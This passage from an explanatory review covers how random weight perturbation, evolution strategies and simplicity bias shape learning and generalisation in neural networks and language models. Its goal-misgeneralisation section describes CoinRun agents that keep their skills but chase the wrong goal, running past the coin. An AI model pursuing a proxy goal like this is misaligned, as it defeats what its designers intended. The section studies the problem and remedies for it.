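Suppose one random network in 1,000 computes the correct function, and the others answer each yes-or-no question at random. With five training examples, about 3% of all networks fit by luck, and only about 3% of the networks that fit are correct. With ten examples, about half of the networks that fit are correct, and with 20, 99.9% are. A training method biased toward the correct function can therefore do much better than random guessing with five examples, but only slightly better with 20.

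As in the guess-and-check theorems, the amount of data needed depends on how probable the correct function was at the start. According to Pakman and colleagues, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard and colleagues, 2025) showed that a function's starting probability can fall roughly exponentially with its complexity, as in the simplicity-bias bound.

Mingard and colleagues also moved the networks towards the chaotic settings that weaken this preference, and the networks generalised less well. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success, because the researchers varied the bias itself. However, it is evidence about how well networks generalise, not how quickly a search finds them.

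Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. They think volume alone is a poor explanation because how well a network generalises depends on the new data as well as its weights. A region of weight space that generalises well when the labels follow a simple rule would do badly if the labels followed a complicated one.

### Guessing around a pretrained model

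Random guesses from scratch have to produce the whole solution. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, instead added random noise to language models that had already gone through pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. If θ stands for the model's weights and s for its score on a task, they define the solution density as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where each entry of ε comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. In words, δ(m) is the chance that one random change improves the score by at least m. Most of the search has already happened at this point, since the draws are centred on weights that took an enormous amount of training to find.

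Gan and Isola measured the density for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using σ = 0.005. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, the share of changed models that at least matched the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

If noise altered only a few answers, at random in both directions, about half of the changed models would match or beat the original, so these shares do not mean that 60% of random changes are useful. The shares may rise with model size simply because larger models withstand this amount of noise better. Gan and Isola's more informative finding is that the share of changes that gained at least five points also rose steadily with model size.

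Most of the improved models were specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 changed models on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, ordering a story's sentences and classifying chemical reactions. The changes that helped most on one task often worsened performance on others, and the rankings for different tasks agreed less in larger models. They call a neighbourhood crowded with such specialists a "thicket".

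A small experiment by Gan and Isola gives some idea of where thickets come from. They trained networks to continue curves, then tried 1,000 random changes, looking for one that continued a particular straight line well. Without pretraining, none came close. After pretraining on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes, the changed networks continued the line in many different ways, some nearly correct. After pretraining on lines alone, the original network was almost perfect, and random changes did not improve it. Variety in the pretraining data seems to matter, but Gan and Isola say they do not yet know exactly how thickets form in large language models.

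### RandOpt

Gan and Isola turned this observation into a method called RandOpt:

1. Draw up to 5,000 random changes to the model's weights, using three noise sizes.
2. Score each changed model on a small training set, usually 200 problems.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. For a new problem, let all 50 answer and take the commonest answer.

The draws are independent, so the method is guess-and-check followed by a vote. Gan and Isola compared it with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods for language models, and with evolution strategies (ES), giving each method the same training computation. The table shows accuracy in percent for the model with three billion weights.

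| Method | Countdown | GSM8K | Story order | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0 | 79.8 | 54.7 | 38.5 |
| Original model, voting | 12.8 | 82.5 | 57.3 | 43.2 |
| PPO | 35.3 | 83.1 | 49.0 | 44.7 |
| GRPO | 32.6 | 83.2 | 56.3 | 49.7 |
| ES | 55.6 | 85.8 | 64.5 | 52.9 |
| ES, voting | 61.9 | 87.9 | 55.0 | 39.8 |
| RandOpt | 58.4 | 87.1 | 56.5 | 42.3 |

RandOpt did well on the two mathematical tasks. On the story and chemistry tasks, it did slightly worse than voting with the original model, so the selected weight changes didn't help there. On Countdown, voting alone raised the original model's accuracy by less than three points, so nearly all of RandOpt's gain came from changing the weights.

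The comparison with single-answer PPO, GRPO and ES favours RandOpt, because it runs 50 models for every new problem. Gan and Isola found that voting helped the other methods too. With a seven-billion-weight model on Countdown, it raised all three to about 79%, and the differences between them shrank as training went on. Without voting, the model with the single best change did considerably worse than the group of 50, though still much better than the original model. Training one model on the group's answers can give it most of the group's advantage. On GSM8K, this raised the three-billion-weight model to 84.3%, compared with 87.1% for the group.

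Some of the improvement is better formatting. In a separate analysis of GSM8K, Gan and Isola used a strict checker that rejected correct numbers not placed after the required marker. RandOpt scored 86.7%, including 19.0 points from problems the original model had solved but formatted wrongly and 12.3 points from problems it had got wrong. Formatting thus accounts for about 61% of the newly accepted answers. The original model scored only about 56% under this checker, compared with 79.8% in the table, so the main comparison presumably used more lenient grading and was less affected by formatting. GRPO's gains also came partly from formatting.

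RandOpt fails without good starting weights. When applied to models without pretraining, it scored near zero on Countdown at every size. It also failed on a pretrained model with 0.1 billion weights, gained little at 0.5 billion and began to work well at about 1.5 billion.

### How much can selection learn?

The number of choices limits how much RandOpt can learn from the training problems. As with randomly drawn Atari networks, the number of its draw is enough to identify a changed model. Choosing one of 5,000 draws conveys at most

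log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12.3 bits.

There are about 10¹²⁰ ways to choose 50 of the 5,000, so the choice conveys at most about 400 bits. A model with three billion 16-bit weights takes up 48 billion bits. Almost everything the changed model can do must therefore come from pretraining, or from the lucky effects of noise on the pretrained model.

Some tasks clearly need more than 12.3 bits. For example, a secret code that arbitrarily replaces each of the 26 letters with another contains about 88 bits. A changed model might already apply part of the code by chance, but selecting one model from 5,000 cannot supply the rest.

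The small number of choices also limits overfitting. RandOpt's draws do not depend on the training problems, so a version of the counting argument behind the Occam bound that allows errors applies. With 95% confidence, none of the 5,000 models scores more than 17 percentage points lower on new problems of the same kind than on the 200 training problems. The margin is wide because, with so many candidates, some will score well by luck. If all 5,000 models had a true accuracy of 50% and made independent errors, the luckiest would still score about 63% on the training problems. For the group of 50, the same calculation gives a margin of 84 points, which is too wide to be a useful guarantee, so the evidence that the group generalises comes from the separate test problems.

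A successful change is "simple relative to the pretrained model" in the sense that it takes only about 12 bits to specify once the model is available. Using this to explain the search's success would be circular, because any change found within 5,000 draws has such a short description, however complicated its effect on the model's behaviour. Calling whatever is likely under the starting distribution "accessible" is circular in the same way. The results on evolution strategies show that a search can also succeed when good changes are extremely rare.

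### Evolution strategies with 30 copies

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used ES to fine-tune all the weights of language models with up to eight billion weights. In each round, they made only 30 noisy copies of the model. They put the populations in earlier work at 10,000 or more, for networks with at most a few million weights. (One of the studies they cite used at most 1,440, according to Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*.)

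Qiu and colleagues reported that ES clearly beat PPO and GRPO on Countdown. The later comparison by Gan and Isola, who used the same models, found a smaller advantage:

| Model and comparison | Original | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights, Qiu and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 billion weights, Gan and Isola | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 |
| 3 billion weights, Qiu and colleagues | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
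| 3 billion weights, Gan and Isola | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 |

(For Qiu and colleagues, the GRPO column shows the better of two settings.) The results for ES are similar in both comparisons, but its lead over PPO vanished for the smallest model. The size of ES's lead over reinforcement learning therefore depends partly on how well the researchers set up the reinforcement learning. The finding that ES works at all with 30 copies is more reliable.

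*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) tested a natural explanation, that pretrained models sit in thickets, so a few of the 30 copies are usually better than the original and ES moves towards them. The paper recorded how many copies beat the current model in each round while fine-tuning a seven-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, with σ = 0.001 and a fixed set of 800 problems. At first, a substantial share of the copies did better. Partway through training that share fell to zero, but the model kept improving.

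#### Progress from worse copies

Dailey and colleagues explain this with the shape of the score near the current weights. Noise changes all seven billion weights, so many that every noisy copy lies almost exactly the same distance from the current model. Near a good solution the score curves downwards in many directions, so every copy loses roughly the same amount. Each copy also gains or loses a little, depending on whether it lies uphill or downhill from the current model. Subtracting the average score removes the common loss and leaves the differences between the copies.

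Suppose the curvature lowers every copy's score by ten points, and the slope typically raises or lowers it by two. The luckiest of 30 copies gains about four points from the slope, so it still scores six points less than the current model. The update averages the 30 random changes, giving positive weight to copies that scored above the group's average and negative weight to those below. With these weights, the uphill parts of the changes add up, while the irrelevant parts mostly cancel.

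In the simplified model that Dailey and colleagues use, the update moves a distance α uphill, where α is the step size, and about α√(d/N) in irrelevant directions, where d is the number of weights and N the number of copies. They used α = 0.0005, half the noise size, so the update moves half as far uphill as a single copy typically does. The whole update is only about 9% as long as the random change to one copy. The loss from curvature grows with the square of the length, so the update's loss is less than 1% of a copy's. In the example, the model gains about one point from the slope and loses less than 0.1 to the curvature.

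With seven billion weights and 30 copies, the irrelevant movement is still about 15,000 times as large as the useful movement. Thirty copies can be enough because the model tolerates this much random movement, not because they measure the slope accurately. In the Sudoku experiment, the average gain per round levelled off at around 30 copies, as the explanation predicts.

Two further tests support the explanation. Dailey and colleagues tried noise small enough for some copies to beat the current model, but training was slower because other fluctuations in the scores hid the small differences between copies. In the second test, they moved the model a normal update's length towards only the best of the 30 copies in each round. The model still improved, but less than when the update used all 30.

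So at this stage, guess-and-check with the same noise would find nothing, while ES makes steady progress. The final model still has a short description compared with its weights. A training run has 500 rounds of 30 copies, and each copy's score is one of 801 possible numbers of correct answers, so the scores take up about 145,000 bits, while the full weights take up 112 billion. The scores, the original model and the random numbers are enough to reconstruct every update. But ES is fast because the scores guide each step. The short description doesn't explain its speed, since a blind search for one particular string of 145,000 bits would still be hopeless.

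#### What else sets the population

The population that ES needs also depends on how the researchers score the copies. Earlier work had fine-tuned language models with a single pair of copies per round, using the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer as the score. This score changes a little with almost any change in the weights. If the score is only the number of correct answers, many copies tie. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied pairs in which one copy receives the opposite noise of the other. With B problems per round, they estimate the probability that the two copies tie as

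q ≈ 1/√(4πB p(1 − p)(1 − r)),

where p is the original model's accuracy and r measures how closely the two copies agree about which problems they get right.

For a model with 1.5 billion weights and 16 problems per round, p was 0.47 and r was 0.42. The formula gives a tie 18.6% of the time, and Cho and Han observed 19%. With two pairs, both tie in only about 4% of rounds, so nearly every round provides some information. Across 12 combinations of model and batch size, five pairs or fewer gave a 95% chance of at least one informative pair.

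Yet training with two pairs collapsed when Cho and Han normalised the differences between copies, which means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Normalising only two numbers always gives the same positive value and its negative, so a lead of one correct answer moves the weights as far as a lead of ten. Without the normalisation, training with two pairs did not collapse in any of the six cases they tried, and it improved the model in five. In the sixth, the smallest model's performance on GSM8K stayed about the same. Cho and Han do not claim that two pairs are always enough, but their experiments show that 30 is not a fixed property of pretrained models.

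Pretraining may be different. Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL, a version of ES that uses structured noise to make very large populations practical. They trained a language model from random weights with populations ranging from two to 1,048,576 and concluded that pretraining needs large populations. EGGROLL reached 3.40 bits per byte on new text (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a model trained by gradient descent, though the two models also had different architectures. But training from random weights does not always require a large population, since Dailey and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 60,000 weights from scratch using only 16 copies per round.

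The contrast suggests that pretraining is much of the reason small populations are later sufficient, but it does not establish that fine-tuning only selects abilities the model already has. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so this measure can reveal abilities that a single attempt would miss. Models trained with reinforcement learning often did worse than the original at large k, because training had concentrated their answers on fewer solutions. Models trained with ES did better than the original at every k up to 128. Some of their improvement may therefore be on problems that the original model practically never solved, although it could also come from solutions that the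 original produced, but very rarely.

### Small changes and narrow targets

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives more direct evidence that useful changes are simple. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, adds a small trained correction to a model's weight matrices, and the effect of this correction normally varies with the input. Gröger and colleagues replaced this effect with its average, which is the same for every input, and kept 85% of the improvement across 17 tasks and 18 models.

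They then trained such constants directly, with one list of numbers per layer. This "shift adapter" reached an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift adapter has about 40,000 numbers and LoRA has 9.2 million. The adapter adds the same numbers for every question, so the rest of the model must do all the processing that depends on the question.

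The same method also shows when an ability becomes available during pretraining. In a model with published intermediate versions, a shift raised text classification accuracy from 57% to 86% after only nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pretraining. Until 105 billion tokens, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer on harder kinds of questions. This fits the idea that the adapter uses abilities pretraining has already produced.

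But 40,000 numbers are far too many to guess, so Gröger and colleagues also measured how precisely a shift has to be set. They scaled and rotated trained shifts for nine behaviours: four traits (such as answering in a given language or persona), three transformations (such as copying the input or returning its last word) and two arbitrary mappings (a letter cipher and a lookup table). The shifts typically kept at least half of their improvement when scaled to between 0.61 and 1.86 times their trained size, or when rotated by up to 50 degrees.

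Gröger and colleagues suggest that random noise produces a specialist when it lands in such a region, and that wide regions are easier to hit. To test this, they drew 300 random changes for each model, kept the 20 that scored best and checked whether any of these still helped on new examples. On GSM8K, the search succeeded in 12 of 18 models. On the nine behaviours, it found a specialist in only eight models. In these eight, success was more common where the region was wider, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The share of cases with a specialist rose from none in the narrowest quarter of regions to 17% in the widest quarter. The three behaviours with the narrowest regions had no specialist in any of the 18 models.

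This is better evidence than the 12-bit description because Gröger and colleagues measured the regions separately from the random search. But the correlation is only moderate, and even in the widest quarter the search failed in 83% of cases. A tolerance of 50 degrees is also strict in high dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, almost all random directions are close to 90 degrees from any given one, and fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ come within 50 degrees. Random specialists therefore probably achieve only a small part of the trained improvement, or achieve it in a different way. The search was also small, since 300 draws would usually miss a change that occurs once in 1,000.

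The failures still count against the idea that random search quickly finds whatever is simple relative to the pretrained model. The search never found three of the nine behaviours, and only two of the nine involve an arbitrary mapping, so at least one of the three was a trait or a transformation. One sentence can describe such a behaviour, and a constant shift can produce most of it. But the success of a random search depends more on the size of the region of weights that produces the behaviour than on the length of the description, and a behaviour with a very short description can have a very small region.

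## When does a preference for simplicity help in new situations?

A preference for simplicity helps if the rule that works everywhere is short in the learner's language and no shorter rule happens to fit the training situations. If a shorter rule does fit, the preference leads the learner to that rule, which may fail when conditions change. The Occam bound does not rule this out, because it covers only new examples of the same kind as the training examples. A harder test is to change the situations, for instance by enlarging a maze or moving its goal.

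### Short programs on longer tasks

Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, trained small state machines for six control tasks. A state machine is always in one of a few modes. Each mode has its own action, and simple conditions determine when to switch to another mode. In one task, a car has to leave a parking space between two other cars, and the learned policy has three main modes:

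1. Drive forward and to the left until the car in front is close.
2. Drive backward and to the right until the car behind is close, then return to mode 1.
3. Once the way out is clear, straighten the car.

This policy also works in tighter spaces, where the car repeats the first two modes more often. A fixed sequence such as "forward, back, forward, out" is just as short, but it works only where one repetition is enough.

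Inala and colleagues tested the policies for the six tasks under harder conditions than in training, such as tighter parking spaces and longer obstacle courses for a quadcopter. The state machines, which needed no more than four modes for any task, succeeded in every trial on four tasks. On the two quadcopter tasks, some trials ended in a collision near the end of the course. Neural networks trained with reinforcement learning mostly did well in training but poorly in the tests, except on two tasks.

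Although compact state machines could solve all six tasks, a standard optimiser did not find them. When Inala and colleagues optimised state machines directly, the machines performed poorly even in training. The successful method first used a model of the physics to work out good action sequences for individual starting positions, with a selection step much like one round of CEM. It then fitted a state machine to these sequences and repeated both steps.

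Another limitation is that the study compared state machines with neural networks, rather than small state machines with large ones. State machines and neural networks differ in much more than length.

### Is it the program or the training?

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* argues that earlier studies put the neural networks at a disadvantage. On the Karel grid tasks, for example, one of the networks that failed received the whole grid as input, while the programs could check only nearby cells. Another network had a local view, but its design was more complicated and included a memory. It often failed to learn even the small tasks.

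The 2025 study instead trained a plain network whose only inputs were the nearby cells and its last action. The table shows average scores on the small training grids and on grids of 100 × 100 cells.

| Task | LEAPS programs | Network, whole grid | Plain network, local view |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
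| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) describes LEAPS, which uses the cross-entropy method (CEM) to find programs from reward alone. Its scores are therefore direct evidence about policy search. In new situations, the programs kept their full score on two tasks but lost most or all of it on two others, so a program found by CEM does not necessarily generalise.

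The plain network did at least as well as LEAPS on all five large grids. Its weights would take far more bits to write down than a short Karel program, but it has few inputs. An agent that sees only nearby cells can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a Karel maze of any size. An agent that sees the whole grid can also learn irrelevant details of the training grids.

In 2018 Abhinav Verma and colleagues found that short programs could drive on new tracks in the car-racing simulator TORCS, whereas networks crashed. The difference came largely from the networks' higher speed. They completed a lap of one training track in 54 seconds, compared with 61 for the program. The 2025 study halved the reward for speed, which slowed the networks to 77 seconds. Of 30 networks, 13 learned to complete this track, and of these, ten could also drive on one test track and nine on the other.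 On a harder training track, only four of 15 networks learned to complete a lap, but all four could also drive on both test tracks, with faster average laps than the programs.

The programs were still more reliable, since all three training runs produced one that worked on new tracks. But this may be because they were less well optimised for speed, and the 2025 study conjectures that faster programs would have crashed too. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) describes a related trade-off in planning tasks, where in some domains a policy that works for every instance cannot also be optimal.

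Parking was difficult for both types of policy. Only two of the 30 state machines and none of the 15 neural networks solved all 100 test positions. But the networks had a slightly higher average success rate in the tests, 18% compared with 16%. Their rate had fallen from 86% in training, while the state machines' rate had fallen from only 26%. The state machines' smaller drop partly reflects how badly most of them did in training.

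Inala and colleagues reported only the best of five runs, chosen by training performance. If two runs in 30 succeed completely, five runs include at least one complete success only about 29% of the time. Their perfect parking result either was lucky or depended on details that differed between the two studies.

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* leaves open that program form can help, and proposes testing it on tasks that need a data structure such as a queue. One example is finding a short path through a maze with few walls, where following a wall no longer helps. In a single run, FunSearch, which has a language model propose programs and keeps the better ones, found breadth-first search after 21 rounds. This textbook algorithm explores nearby cells before more distant ones and works on a map of any size. A neural network with memory averaged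 only 0.09 out of 1 on the small training maps, so the test could not show whether a good neural solution would have generalised. The language model had also very probably seen the algorithm in its training data, and the program could jump between distant cells, which a walking agent cannot do.

### A simple policy with the wrong goal

A simple policy that works well in training can also fail in new situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills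 in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

"Go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward in every training level. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a policy that only cycled through rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference may be because the trained agent was better at staying alive.

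Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn goals that are simpler or that provide more frequent feedback, but they did not measure simplicity. "Go right" is plausibly simpler for a network that sees only pixels, because it does not require recognising a coin. It also gives the agent something to do at every step, and that alone could make it easier to learn. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. "Yellow" is not obviously a simpler description than "line", so this choice reflects what is easy for the network to learn.

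The vocabulary also affects which goal is simple. If a policy language has a module for heading to the nearest coin, like the module for power dots in Ms. Pac-Man, seeking the coin and going right each take one rule. A preference for short policies would no longer favour going right.

Changing the training levels helps too. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find it anywhere. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, training needed more variety. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

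### How rare can the exceptions be?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can accept a policy that pursues the wrong goal if doing so lowers the score in only a small share of training levels. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and a policy that pursues the wrong goal gets the best possible score in 99% of training levels. Even if it scores 0 in the other 1%, its average score is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best can therefore accept this one. Now suppose that in 90% of levels after training, pursuing the wrong goal can lower the score by more than 0.5. The policy's average score may then be more than 0.45 below the best possible.

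The theorem shows only that training can accept such a policy. Which acceptable policy training returns depends on the learner's biases, including any preference for simplicity, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not model these biases.

One remedy is to train on the levels where the policy has the highest regret, which is the gap between its score and that of the best possible policy. A policy that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so training soon includes more of those levels. If a policy's worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the smallest achievable, its average score is within 0.01 of the best for any mix of the available levels. In experiments with mazes and other grid worlds, regret-based methods were less likely to produce the wrong goal than training on a fixed distribution, but they did not always prevent it. The approach also depends on designers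 being able to generate the exceptional levels and reward the right behaviour in them.

### Changing the strength of the bias

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) varied the preference for simplicity more directly, in supervised learning, by changing the activation function that each neuron applies to its summed input. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Earlier work had identified ReLU as an important cause of neural networks' preference for simple functions.

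Teney and colleagues drew each new activation function through about 50 adjustable points, so it could be smooth, wavy or jagged. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve predictions on data the network had not trained on. The researchers measured complexity by adding up the rises and falls in a network's output along a straight line between two training examples. The total is 1 if the output rises steadily from 0 to 1, and 3 if it rises to 1, falls back to 0 and rises to 1 again.

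On four standard image collections, learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU, and those that started from ReLU turned into smooth versions of it that were already in common use. Learned activation functions clearly helped when the network had to predict the class as a number on a scale instead of choosing among ten classes, and the resulting networks computed more complex functions. The images and correct answers were the same in both cases, so the form of the output can affect how much simplicity is useful.

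Teney and colleagues also tested 16 tabular datasets, on which ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees. Learned activation functions closed this gap. The best function was simple for some datasets and more complex for others. Changing the activation function also changed how common complex functions were among nearby settings of the weights. This fits the idea behind the volume hypothesis that a network's design can favour some functions regardless of the training method.

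In a test of shortcuts, each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either part was enough to predict the label. A ReLU network relied only on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A different activation function made the network use the photograph more, but with enough training the network still came to rely mainly on the digit. Teney and colleagues learned that activation function from separate examples in which only the photograph predicted the label, so they had to know which feature they wanted the network to use.

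The algorithmic tasks included modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 12 + 1 gives 0 with modulus 13. On this task, a network with a learned activation function converged about ten times faster than one with ReLU. Modular addition has a very short description, but the usual bias was a poor fit because it favours smooth functions, and the result jumps back to zero whenever the sum reaches the modulus.

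These experiments used small networks, and the outer loop selected activation functions for accuracy, not complexity. The functions can also differ in useful ways other than complexity. On one image dataset, for example, networks with ReLU and networks with learned functions reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity.

#### Different kinds of change

In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues used synthetic data to study the pitfalls of simplicity bias. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) summarises this work as evidence that too strong a bias contributes to poor performance on unfamiliar data and to vulnerability to adversarial attacks, which are small input changes designed to cause errors.

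Chang and colleagues found a more mixed pattern in CLIP, a family of large pretrained models that link images and text. They defined simplicity bias as responding more to coarse image patterns than to fine ones, and adjusted its strength by smoothing activation functions or rescaling internal signals. Models with a stronger bias did better on unfamiliar kinds of images but were less robust to direct attacks.

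Time-series forecasting gives a similar result. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) found that processing data in longer blocks favours slow changes over fast ones. Longer blocks work well on standard benchmarks but can harm forecasts of chaotic systems, whose fast changes contain essential information.

### When a shortcut costs less than the truth

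Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predicted when a learner would move from a shortcut to a more complex rule. They treat learning as compression in two parts. The first part states a rule, and the second records the correct labels with the help of the rule's predictions. The total length is

L + N × c,

where L is the number of bits needed to state the rule, N is the number of examples and c is the average number of bits needed to record each label. An ideal compressor chooses the rule with the smallest total.

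As an illustration with invented bit counts, suppose the labels are yes or no, equally often. A shortcut takes 20 bits to state and is right 90% of the time. The true rule takes 200 bits and is always right. With the shortcut, recording a label costs

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

on average. With the true rule it costs nothing. The learner could also list every label at one bit each, without using a rule.

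| Examples | List of labels | Shortcut | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 29 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 67 | 200 |
| 300 | 300 | 161 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 489 | 200 |

With fewer than about 38 examples, listing the labels takes the fewest bits. The shortcut then takes the fewest until about 384 examples, when encoding its errors takes as many bits as the 180 extra needed to state the true rule. If the shortcut were wrong only 1% of the time, the learner would switch to the true rule at about 2,230 examples. If the shortcut were never wrong in training, the learner would never switch, however many examples it had. This happens in CoinRun when the coin is always at the right-hand end.

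Noise delays the switch as well. If 5% of the labels are flipped at random, the learner must also record errors for the true rule, whose advantage shrinks from 0.47 to 0.30 bits per example. The learner then needs about 604 examples instead of 384.

More data can eventually do harm too. Suppose the 5% of exceptions are not random but depend on where each example was collected. A third rule takes 2,000 bits, uses incidental details to identify the source, and predicts 99% of the labels. After about 8,750 examples, this rule gives the shortest total description of the data, but it may fail on examples from a new source. The true rule gives the shortest description only between about 604 and 8,750 examples, and in that range the preference for simplicity keeps the learner from using the incidental details.

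Marty and colleagues tested both kinds of switch with images of handwritten digits. The network had to tell whether a digit was below or above five. Colour was a simple but unreliable clue, while small watermarks were highly predictive but required memorising many patterns. The researchers varied how reliable and complex the clues were, then compared the predicted switching points with those of trained networks and found a correlation of 0.976.

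However, they did not measure complexity independently of learning. To estimate L, they trained networks on data in which only one clue was informative, then added up the extra errors the networks made before learning it. A "simple" rule here is one that a network can learn from few examples. The theory still predicts which clue a network will use when several are available, but it does not show that a short description in any other language would produce the same result. The real networks also changed gradually from one clue to another, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

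### The conditions in policy search

Experiments with policy search support the idea that a preference for simplicity helps in new situations only when the true rule is simple in the learner's language. LEAPS found programs for two Karel tasks that also worked on much larger grids, and three rules solve a Blocks World task with any number of blocks. But LEAPS's results on the other Karel tasks show that a suitable language is not enough, because the search must also find the right program.

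The CoinRun experiments are only indirect evidence about policy search, because the agents learned from estimates of future reward as well as from scores. But accidental shortcuts have also appeared in CEM itself. CERRLA's two-rule Blocks World policies were optimal with the three blocks used in training but not with more.

Scarce and noisy data rule out fewer alternatives, so the learner's preferences matter more. A preference for simplicity then helps if the true rule is the simplest one that fits, but shortcuts are also harder to detect with such data. *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (2019) reports that policies learned from one to five demonstrations generalised substantially to new situations. But demonstrations show the learner the right actions, while policy search provides only scores. None of the policy-search experiments described here varied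 the amount of data or noise to see when a preference for simple policies begins to help in new situations.

The compression formula does not apply directly to CEM. In the formula, the penalty for errors grows with every example. In Ms. Pac-Man, each policy's score is an average over three games, so playing more games only makes the ranking less noisy. Rare exceptions are especially easy to miss because they don't come up in most policies' three games.

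The Ms. Pac-Man experiments tested policies only in the training maze, so they cannot show whether the decay of the slot probabilities helps in other mazes. A direct test would be to train policies with several decay factors, on one maze and on many, and compare their scores in new mazes. Training time should be kept the same or varied separately, because simple policies can score higher early in a search even when more complex ones would eventually overtake them.
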